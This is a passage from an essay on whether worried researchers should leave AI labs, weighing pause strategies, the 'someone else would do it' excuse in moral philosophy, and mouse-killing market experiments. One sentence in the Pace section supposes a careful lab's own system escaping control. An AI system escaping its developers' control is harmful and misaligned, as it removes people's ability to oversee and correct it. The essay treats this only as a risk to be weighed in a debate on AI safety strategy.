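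Whether this argument works depends on a few probabilities. Let *q* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that things go well if there is one, and *c* the chance that they go well without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

Suppose that *a* is 90 percent and that a wave of resignations raises *q* by one percentage point but also lowers *c* by weakening the careful companies. The resignations help overall only if *c* falls by less than the amount in the last column.

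| Chance of a pause before | Chance that things go well without one | Largest fall in that chance that resignations can cause and still help |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0.82 points |
| 50% | 10% | 1.63 points |

In the first row, Alexander is right unless resignations help a pause about twice as much as they hurt the careful companies. In the last row, resignations can be worthwhile even if they hurt the careful companies considerably more than they help a pause, because there is less to lose under Plan C and a smaller chance of needing it. People who agree completely about the effects of a resignation could therefore still disagree about whether to resign.

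Replaceability affects how far *c* falls. If an equally careful person takes over, *c* hardly changes and Alexander's objection to that resignation no longer applies. So anyone who tells an alignment researcher at a careful lab to stay for the sake of Plan C must believe that she is hard to replace, at least in her concern about the risk. People often also tell her that quitting is pointless because the lab won't notice, which implies nearly the opposite. These two arguments for staying are consistent only if her skills are common and her concern is rare.

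### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly review of AI news, accepts much of this. He agrees that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both futures.

He doesn't think it follows that each person must do so. If plenty of people are already working on Plan C, one more person may do the most good by pushing for a pause. Mowshowitz also thinks that most of the actions help both plans, but by different amounts. He concedes that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he isn't sure. In the table's terms, *c* might rise when people resign, for instance if a company became more careful to avoid losing anyone else.

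He and Alexander disagree partly about evidence that now exists. He argues in his essay that people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously get results. The attention that followed Coxon's post is better evidence of an effect on awareness than on *q*, because it's much easier to make people worry than to get governments to sign an agreement.

Mowshowitz respects those who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause, but he isn't fully convinced. He thinks it could be difficult but very doable. He adds that superintelligence might be disastrous even if somebody solves alignment, so a careful company that completed all four steps of Plan C could still end up with a bad result.

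### A pause with conditions

Geoffrey Irving, a long-standing AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. If no other developer follows, the lab resumes. It keeps its researchers employed during the pause by moving them to alignment work and to products based on its existing models.

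A short pause limits how much a careful company can lose. If it is three months ahead and pauses for one, it still has a lead of up to two months when it restarts, and it has spent a month on alignment. A company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than writing a definition that every developer will accept. It can adjust the terms later if others want to join.

A supporter of Plan C might reply that the company should save its lead for the end, when it has a much more capable model to study and to help with the research, but this assumes it will still have a lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to end up at less than a month. If so, Plan C gives its safety researchers very little time at the critical moment, and the careful company loses little by stopping early because it has little advantage to protect. CA23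 does credit Anthropic with better-behaved models than OpenAI's and with probably improving some competitors' safety practices, which are benefits of having a careful company in the race even without a long lead.

Irving also disagrees with Alexander about which kind of promise is easier to get from a company. A promise to pause if everyone else does sounds like a smaller commitment than simply pausing, but it requires the company to decide, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals have really stopped or would stop if it did. Irving doesn't think companies tend to act on such evidence. If one company actually paused, the others would at least have something definite to respond to.

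Small steps of this kind may be more realistic than they sound. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that around the start of December Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing the frontier, describing steps Anthropic had already taken unilaterally. However, a company can take useful steps alone and still be far from a pause.

An individual can do something similar by refusing capabilities work, as in Gao's pledge, and asking for a transfer to alignment. She can then still raise her concerns inside the lab without doing the work that worries her most. The lab might agree, or its refusal might show how much it values safety. It may still give the capabilities work to somebody else, so refusing slows that work no more than resigning would.

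### What if every side reasoned this way?

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the form of Alexander's reasoning. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and a cruder kind of national or corporate ambition. In both cases, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and they are the good side, so they should build it first.

Buterin bases his reply on a principle he says he learned from Alexander's essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Alexander once recommended logical debate over violence because debate favours whoever is right, while violence works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test. Employees of a reckless company or people in another country can also believe that they are the careful ones. If they all act on that belief, everyone races and each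 group thinks the others forced it to.

This is a stronger objection to a general policy than to one person's decision. If two labs both stay in the race because each sincerely believes it is the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. But a researcher at the lab that really is more careful can still say that her own reason is good, and independent assessments might support her. Buterin would probably answer that she should trust this thought less because almost everyone has it. He has only medium confidence in his own conclusions.

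*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the main part of Alexander's reply to him on X. Alexander wants a mutual pause between governments or, failing that, a pause among the careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the next step should be for the better side to surrender. He thinks countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't want one to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.

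Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons miss what is unusual about AI. In one of his own comparisons, a country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to seize power by threatening human extinction. A second country races to build the same arsenal so that it can make the threat first. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the first country should then reward the second.

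The two sets of examples differ because a careful AI company may make human extinction more likely, if its research speeds up its rivals or its own system escapes control, while a Ukrainian soldier who stays at his post does not. Alexander's comparison works if the danger comes mainly from the worst competitor, and Pace's works if every competitor adds to it. Most people in this debate would probably accept that both are partly true. The choice between them depends on how much of the danger a careful lab causes itself, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

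### Decker's support for Alexander

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that precautions require money and time that only companies with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up that was hiring engineers, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship, and it doesn't affect whether his arguments are sound, but Mechanize has an interest in people taking AI jobs.

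He first argues that a pause now would come too early and waste a lead that careful companies may need later. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, partly because there are too few robots to keep an AI running after a catastrophe. He also thinks the enormous amount of computing each new model needs rules out a sudden leap in ability. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless.

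Computing costs are a reasonable ground for doubting a leap within hours, but they are weaker evidence against one within three years, given that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If Decker is right that the danger is years away, a researcher at a lab can wait and resign later, but any capabilities work she does in the meantime brings the danger closer.

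Decker also argues that if activists say no decent person works at a lab, companies will treat every warning as an attack and stop listening. This is a real drawback of demanding that everyone leave, and Alexander's definition of SURA does describe a moral obligation. Bengio's letter seems less open to the objection because he explicitly declines to judge those who stay.

Decker's last point is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until it's solved would be permanent. He argues that people will have to accept "solved enough", as they do with communication, where nobody can prove that they have understood someone else. But a pause can end without certainty. Irving's version ends if nobody else joins, and a government could set a standard of evidence well short of proof. Still, Decker has shown that people who want a pause should say in advance what would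 end it.

### Which disagreements are about replaceability

People would still disagree about much of this question even if they knew exactly who would fill each vacant job. The table groups the main disagreements by the kind of fact that would settle them.

| Disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether alignment posts go to equally able people | who applies, and how long posts stay empty |
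| Whether a successor would do less lasting research | what new hires work on |
| Whether trailing companies would replace a leader that paused | how far behind they are, and whether they would pause too |
| Whether resignations bring a pause closer | what governments and companies do afterwards |
| Whether careful companies can make superintelligence safe without a pause | progress on alignment, and the time they have |
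| Whether to follow a rule that would be harmful if everyone used it | moral argument as well as evidence |

The first two rows concern the replaceability of a person and the third that of a company, and one can be easy to replace when the other is not. A rich lab might replace a researcher in a month, while no rival could take the lab's place for a year. Her departure then does little to the lab, but the race could change if the whole lab decided to stop. A specialist may also be very hard to replace at a company whose competitors are only three weeks behind, so that her leaving hurts the company badly but barely slows AI in general.

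Alexander and his critics disagree mostly about the fourth and fifth rows. Hiring data wouldn't resolve that, but discussion might narrow the disagreement. Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it spent a long time exchanging private drafts on whether to put effort into aligning AI or slowing it down. They report in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together.

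### From companies to countries

Nearly all of this concerns private labs, but Alexander's definition of SURA also covers countries. As he describes them, SURA's supporters would want a safety-minded United States to restrict AI even if it expected China to continue. Someone who works on an American national program to prevent a Chinese lead is applying Plan C at the level of a country. Buterin's question is harder to avoid between countries, because a Chinese researcher can make the same argument about the United States, and neither researcher can easily inspect the other's program.

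Halberstadt's premise is weaker for a state program, because a classified alignment job is more likely to stay empty if a worried researcher turns it down. This is a reason to take the job if the work would make the system safer.

Irving's conditional pause would also be difficult to apply to a national program. A private lab can announce that it has stopped training, and its customers and former staff may notice if it hasn't. A secret program would have to convince a rival government that it had stopped, without revealing what it had been building. Unless the two countries could check each other's data centres, the rival would have little reason to stop too, and the program would soon start again.

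## Is the work wrong even if someone else would do it?

A researcher who is sure that a program would replace her can still think it wrong to do the work. The replacement excuse is that a harmful act is acceptable because someone else would have done it anyway. Even knowing exactly what difference her refusal would make doesn't settle whether the excuse is valid, because people also disagree about whether it matters who does the harm.

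### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism*, Smart and Williams (1973) debate whether an act's results alone make it right or wrong. Williams thinks they do not. One of his two main examples is George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered work on them that a more zealous chemist would otherwise do.

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. Neither man is keen on such weapons, and the chemist admits that he wants George to have the job partly because a rival candidate is zealous about the work.

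George therefore knows that both premises of the case for staying are true, and his family also needs the money. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm results, would say he should obviously take the job, but Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. If that were true, what George had to do would depend largely on the other chemist's ambitions. Even if George had built much of his life around opposing these weapons, he would have to drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans meant that dropping it would produce a better outcome overall. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions.

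Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept but, unlike a utilitarian, he doesn't find this obvious. He thinks Jim should take seriously the difference between killing someone and making a choice that leads Pedro to kill them.

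A utilitarian might try to reach Williams's answer about George by counting less obvious effects, such as George's guilt or the example he sets. Williams objects that if taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to regard the guilt as irrational, and that George isn't prominent enough for anyone to follow his example. The second objection wouldn't apply to a well-known AI researcher.

### The price of clean hands

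The philosopher Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper later translated into Polish (Glover, 2003). He thinks that people who refuse on grounds like George's may protect their own moral purity in a way that harms other people. If the zealous chemist does speed up the research, the victims of the weapons suffer for the sake of George's integrity.

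Glover illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave an onion to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away and shouts that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover compares her to someone who is too possessive about their own virtue.

Glover also separates judging a person from judging what they do. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would admire the feeling that stopped him but still think he had chosen wrongly. He would be less impressed if Jim explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and wanted to keep his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

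This reply is most convincing when many lives clearly depend on the choice, and in Jim's case Williams more or less agrees with it. George would only slow down some research by taking the job, and nobody knows how many people that would save. Most researchers in an AI program are closer to George's position than to Jim's.

### A hundred bandits and a hundred beans

Glover thinks the excuse that someone else would do the work would justify too much. Someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, so if the excuse works for a weapons scientist, it seems to work for the killer and the guard too. But he finds the excuse surprisingly hard to refute if we judge acts mainly by their results.

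He first deals with a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans. The next week they have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so this time every bandit takes one bean from each bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry.

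Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm to the village. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If a hundred researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by less than four days, which nobody would notice. By Glover's principle, each is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm the lost year causes.

But the principle doesn't defeat the replacement excuse. A bandit who knows that somebody else will take his beans if he stays at home can say that the villagers would lose just as much without him. Glover thinks it doesn't help to ask what would happen if everyone behaved like this, either. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a proper description of an act has to include how other people will behave. We would then have to ask what would happen if everyone whose refusal would change nothing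 took the job, and again nothing would change.

Glover answers the replacement excuse mostly by pointing to side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work could look for more useful research, while the person who would replace him may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal on principle may also lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas a rival who lost the job to him would probably just complain about the lack of posts. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

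Glover is also doubtful about taking the job in order to do it slowly. The scientist would have to deceive his employer constantly, and Glover thinks it is hard to confine that much lying to one part of one's life. The scientist might also come to despise himself, even if he believed his reasons were good, and people who lose their self-respect find it harder to behave well.

These effects aren't always enough to make the work wrong. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might be justified in taking the job, and George fits that description rather well.

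### When the team can't be replaced

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

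He needed a way to decide who belongs to the group that does the harm, since otherwise one could add any innocent bystander to it. He chose the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example, that group is the two people who fired.

An AI program can have the same structure. Suppose a project needs ten specialists, and only three qualified people outside it would join. If up to three of the ten leave, the project continues at full strength. If four leave, it has only nine people and stops. Each researcher can correctly say that the program would replace her if she alone left, even though it couldn't replace four or more who left together.

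Glover's principle of divisibility has little to say about her because a single departure changes nothing at the project. Parfit's test includes her. Any four of the ten could have stopped the work, so there are 210 such groups, and each researcher belongs to 84 of them. (Parfit wrote as if there would be one smallest group, so this stretches his wording, but the same reasoning seems to apply.)

One could agree that the team is doing something wrong but deny that each member is. If the other nine are certain to stay, one member's leaving won't stop the project, and Parfit's argument doesn't change that. But it does give her a reason to find out whether three colleagues share her doubts before she concludes that she can't make a difference.

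The argument is weaker when the supply of replacements is unlimited. Everyone inside the program could then leave at once without stopping it. The smallest group that could prevent the harm would have to include people who are only waiting to be asked, and it seems odd to say that those people are already part of a group doing harm. George's case is like this, because the other chemist is ready to start.

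Parfit accepted replaceability reasoning in another of his examples. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to work the lift that will save them. I could be the fourth, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. If I go, a fifth person will take my place at the lift. Parfit thinks I should go, because then everyone is saved. Crediting each rescuer with a quarter of the miners would imply that I should stay, since 25 is more than 10, and the ten others would die needlessly. The argument that worried researchers should leave easily filled lab jobs to others has the same logic.

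### MacAskill on harm and integrity

MacAskill is willing to grant that Williams is right about George, but he argues that many people in what he calls morally controversial careers, mainly those earning to give, are in a different position. These careers include jobs in oil, arms and parts of finance, but not what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

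MacAskill starts with the objection that such work harms people. He replies that carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, so his altruistic oil engineer makes nobody worse off as long as she emits no more than her replacement would, and her donations make some people better off. He thinks the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood this, just as the captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer.

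A financial trader's career is harder to justify. If she speculates on wheat, she may hurt different poor people from the ones her replacement would have hurt, and the people she hurts would have been better off if she hadn't taken the job. MacAskill thinks her career can still be justified if she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, and if the good she does with her earnings far outweighs the harm. He doesn't think, for example, that it would be right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians.

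AI programs can cause both kinds of harm. If a government loses control of a very powerful system, everyone is at risk, as with emissions. But a system that picks targets for air strikes harms particular people, and another engineer's version might pick different targets. Killing is also part of such a system's purpose, so its designer can't easily call the deaths a side effect. MacAskill counts the arms industry as controversial rather than reprehensible, but his defence of the trader doesn't fit someone who designs weapons.

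MacAskill then turns to integrity. Someone who cares about the climate may hate the thought of working for an oil company, but MacAskill thinks this aversion is a mistake if she could protect the climate better by working there. Integrity would then require her to change her mind about the job. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated to pay for Karl Marx's research. If George opposes chemical weapons only because of what they do to people, it seems to follow that he should take the laboratory job, even though MacAskill grants Williams that he should not. Williams could answer that George is committed to having no part in such weapons, and that a calculation about their victims doesn't show this commitment is mistaken.

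MacAskill's other example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. Almost everyone admires him, so MacAskill thinks any objection to controversial careers has to explain why he was right. But his case supports only people who do something comparable. A researcher who works as hard as her successor would, and uses her position for nothing else, can't appeal to it.

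### The hitman's victim

Critics worry that an argument like MacAskill's sets no limit on what work is acceptable. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work for Wall Street*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that replaceability could justify anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as someone equally qualified was willing to do it. MacAskill had said a morally sensitive person probably couldn't bring themselves to pursue a reprehensible career. The post replies that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good.

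In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that replaceability doesn't excuse acts that are wrong in themselves, such as seriously violating people's rights, but could matter for jobs that only contribute to harm indirectly. The post's author replies with the example of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill him on its own. The job still seems reprehensible. This is close to Parfit's point about the two people who shot the same man.

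80,000 Hours raised a similar objection in its 2015 correction. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it's still wrong for you to shoot the victim first. The victim would have died a moment later anyway, so the wrongness can't depend on your making him worse off.

Jim also shoots someone who was about to die, and Williams thinks he is probably right to. But Jim saves nineteen people, while nobody gains when you shoot before the hitman does. So the objection shows that replaceability alone doesn't justify a harmful act, but it doesn't rule out doing harm to prevent much more of it. A researcher who says only that her successor would do exactly the same work is like the person who shoots first, though she is a little more like Jim if she can show that she makes the program less dangerous.

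Benjamin Todd, who wrote the correction, had been more confident three years earlier. In his thesis on career choice, he accepted that there may be moral limits on what one can do for a good cause, but argued that a job's consequences are often large enough to outweigh them. By 2017, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advised also asking whether there is an emergency, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the people affected consent, and whether anyone is being exploited. It concluded that some jobs in finance are impermissible and that others might be justified.

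### Doing harm, helping with it and failing to prevent it

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing doing harm, being complicit in it, and failing to prevent it. An engineer who writes the software that selects people for an air strike does harm, together with the officers who use it. Someone who maintains the program's computers, or whose good name reassures politicians about it, is complicit, meaning they knowingly help others commit a wrong. A former employee who could warn the public but keeps quiet fails to prevent harm.

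Being replaceable affects these people's responsibility differently. If nothing the former employee could say would change what the program does, she hasn't failed to prevent anything. But a getaway driver is still complicit in a robbery, even if the robbers could easily have hired another driver. An engineer's software still kills people, even if someone else would have written it. It's less clear how being replaceable affects the responsibility of someone whose research makes a disaster more likely, because many other people would have to make bad decisions before anyone was harmed.

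The argument for staying accuses the person who leaves of failing to prevent whatever extra harm the successor does. How serious that is depends on how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. Take the invented researcher who would do 10 units of harm a year, with a successor who would do 12.5, and assume that someone is certain to fill her post. If she thinks doing harm is *w* times as bad as failing to prevent it, staying is better only when

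10 × *w* < 12.5

So the researcher should leave if *w* is more than 1.25. Jim would kill one person to prevent twenty deaths, so he should accept the captain's offer unless *w* is more than 20. Someone who thinks doing harm is twice as bad as allowing it (*w* = 2) would tell Jim to shoot and the researcher to resign. Williams gives similar answers, though he would probably dislike putting a number on the difference.

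Glover would set *w* at 1 until someone gave him a good argument for a higher figure. He doubts that a deliberate act is worse than a deliberate omission with the same foreseeable bad result. Williams thinks the distinction between acting and not acting matters a great deal but is too unclear to decide hard cases. He relies more on whether the harm comes from George's own projects or somebody else's.

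### Ten euros or a mouse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else will do the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Of those who decided alone, 45.9 percent let the mouse die. When one buyer and one seller could bargain over a mouse, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to let it die for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, where another seller might make the deal if one refused, 75.9 percent were willing.

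People in the markets had several rounds, while those who decided alone did so once, so this result could come from repetition rather than from markets weakening people's morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got the same main result, then ran the additional treatments needed to separate the two explanations. They found that repetition made the difference, not trading.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the replacement excuse more directly. In their experiment, 124 people decided alone whether to have one mouse killed and receive €10, or spare it and receive nothing. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each person who chose to kill received €10, and all eight of the group's mice died if at least one person did so. Anyone who expected somebody else in the group to take the money could conclude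 that refusing was pointless.

When participants decided alone, 46.0 percent chose to kill a mouse. In the groups, 58.6 percent chose to kill, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. These figures may understate the effect, because a group member whose refusal did matter would have saved eight mice instead of one.

Every mouse in the groups died, but nearly all of them would have died even if people had been as willing to refuse in a group as they were alone. One person could condemn all eight mice, and the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse was only 0.54^8, or 0.7 percent. Many dangerous technologies are similar, since it may take only one willing developer to build them.

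### What refusing was worth

Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model. Refusing costs €10 for certain, but it saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Someone who cares only about results should refuse when

*b* × *c* > €10

where *b* is the chance that everyone else refuses and *c* is how much saving the eight mice is worth to them. If *b* is 50 percent, they should refuse if the mice are worth more than €20 to them. If it is 10 percent, the mice have to be worth more than €100.

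The less likely participants thought their choice was to matter, the more likely they were to kill (a correlation of −0.54). Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 percent would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone. So the groups did something that very few of their members would have done by themselves, which is roughly what Parfit worried about.

Of those who were certain that their choice wouldn't matter, 17.9 percent still turned down the money. The model estimates that 13.6 percent of people follow a rule against killing whatever the result. If researchers are similar, some would leave a program on principle even if everyone believed it was unstoppable, but most would stay.

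A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. People again chose the money for themselves more often in groups, and became more selfish when they repeated the experiment. In a version where they decided one after another, almost nobody gave up the money once they knew someone before them had taken it.

### When a norm blocks the excuse

People seem less likely to use the excuse that someone else would do it when others clearly condemn the act. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) compared situations in which only one participant could act selfishly with situations in which another participant could do it instead. The 2017 working paper reported that people didn't use the excuse where a social norm marked the act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, people were more inclined to be selfish if somebody else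 could otherwise take the opportunity. The published version says only that the data are consistent with norms limiting the excuse.

The mouse experiment fits this explanation if people disagree about killing a mouse for money, and the 46 percent who did it when alone suggest that they do. Researchers disagree at least as much about working on a national AI program, which some regard as dangerous and others as a duty to their country, so many of them are likely to use the excuse. A refusal might do some good by making the work look less respectable, as Glover hoped the weapons scientist's refusal would. A clearer norm against the work could make it harder for the next person to use the excuse.

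### Convenient beliefs

A researcher with a large salary has a motive to believe that the program would replace her. People do adjust their beliefs to suit their interests. In one well-known experiment, participants avoided finding out whether the choice that paid them more would hurt someone else. In another, people who could take money from a partner came to think worse of the partner's honesty. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated both, along with a third study of excuses. They fully reproduced the first and broadly reproduced the main findings of the other two, though with smaller effects.

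Experience can make such beliefs worse. Giorgia Romagnoli, Ziegler and a colleague ran markets in which people could trade many units, so anyone who refused could expect others to trade instead. According to a University of Bologna seminar notice, moral restraint disappeared, mainly because of the replacement excuse. Participants also came to believe that others were less moral than they were. Someone who has spent years in a competitive lab may have come to underestimate the morals of the people who would take her job in the same way.

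The mouse experiment shows that the belief can also be accurate. Self-deception doesn't seem to have been its main cause. Participants stated their beliefs after choosing, so those who took the money might have told themselves that refusing was pointless, but observers with nothing to gain made very similar predictions about the charity version. If anything, people in the mouse groups overestimated how much their own choice mattered. About half thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that the other seven would all refuse. Given how often people actually refused, the chance was about 0.2 percent, so refusing made sense on results alone only for someone who valued the mice at about €4,800 or more.

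A motive to believe something is a reason to check it more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. People who want to leave can also have convenient beliefs, such as that their resignation will alert the public. A researcher could ask someone with no stake in her decision how quickly the program would fill her post, or look up how long the last vacancy took to fill.

Governments use the excuse as well. Falk and colleagues cite Boris Johnson, who as Foreign Secretary told Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would quickly take over, with fewer scruples. Parliament could have checked this by finding out which countries could supply the same weapons and on what conditions. Even if he was right, Parliament would still have had to decide whether Britain should sell them.

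Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, helped hide the company's losses before it collapsed in 2001. After serving his prison sentence, he said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."
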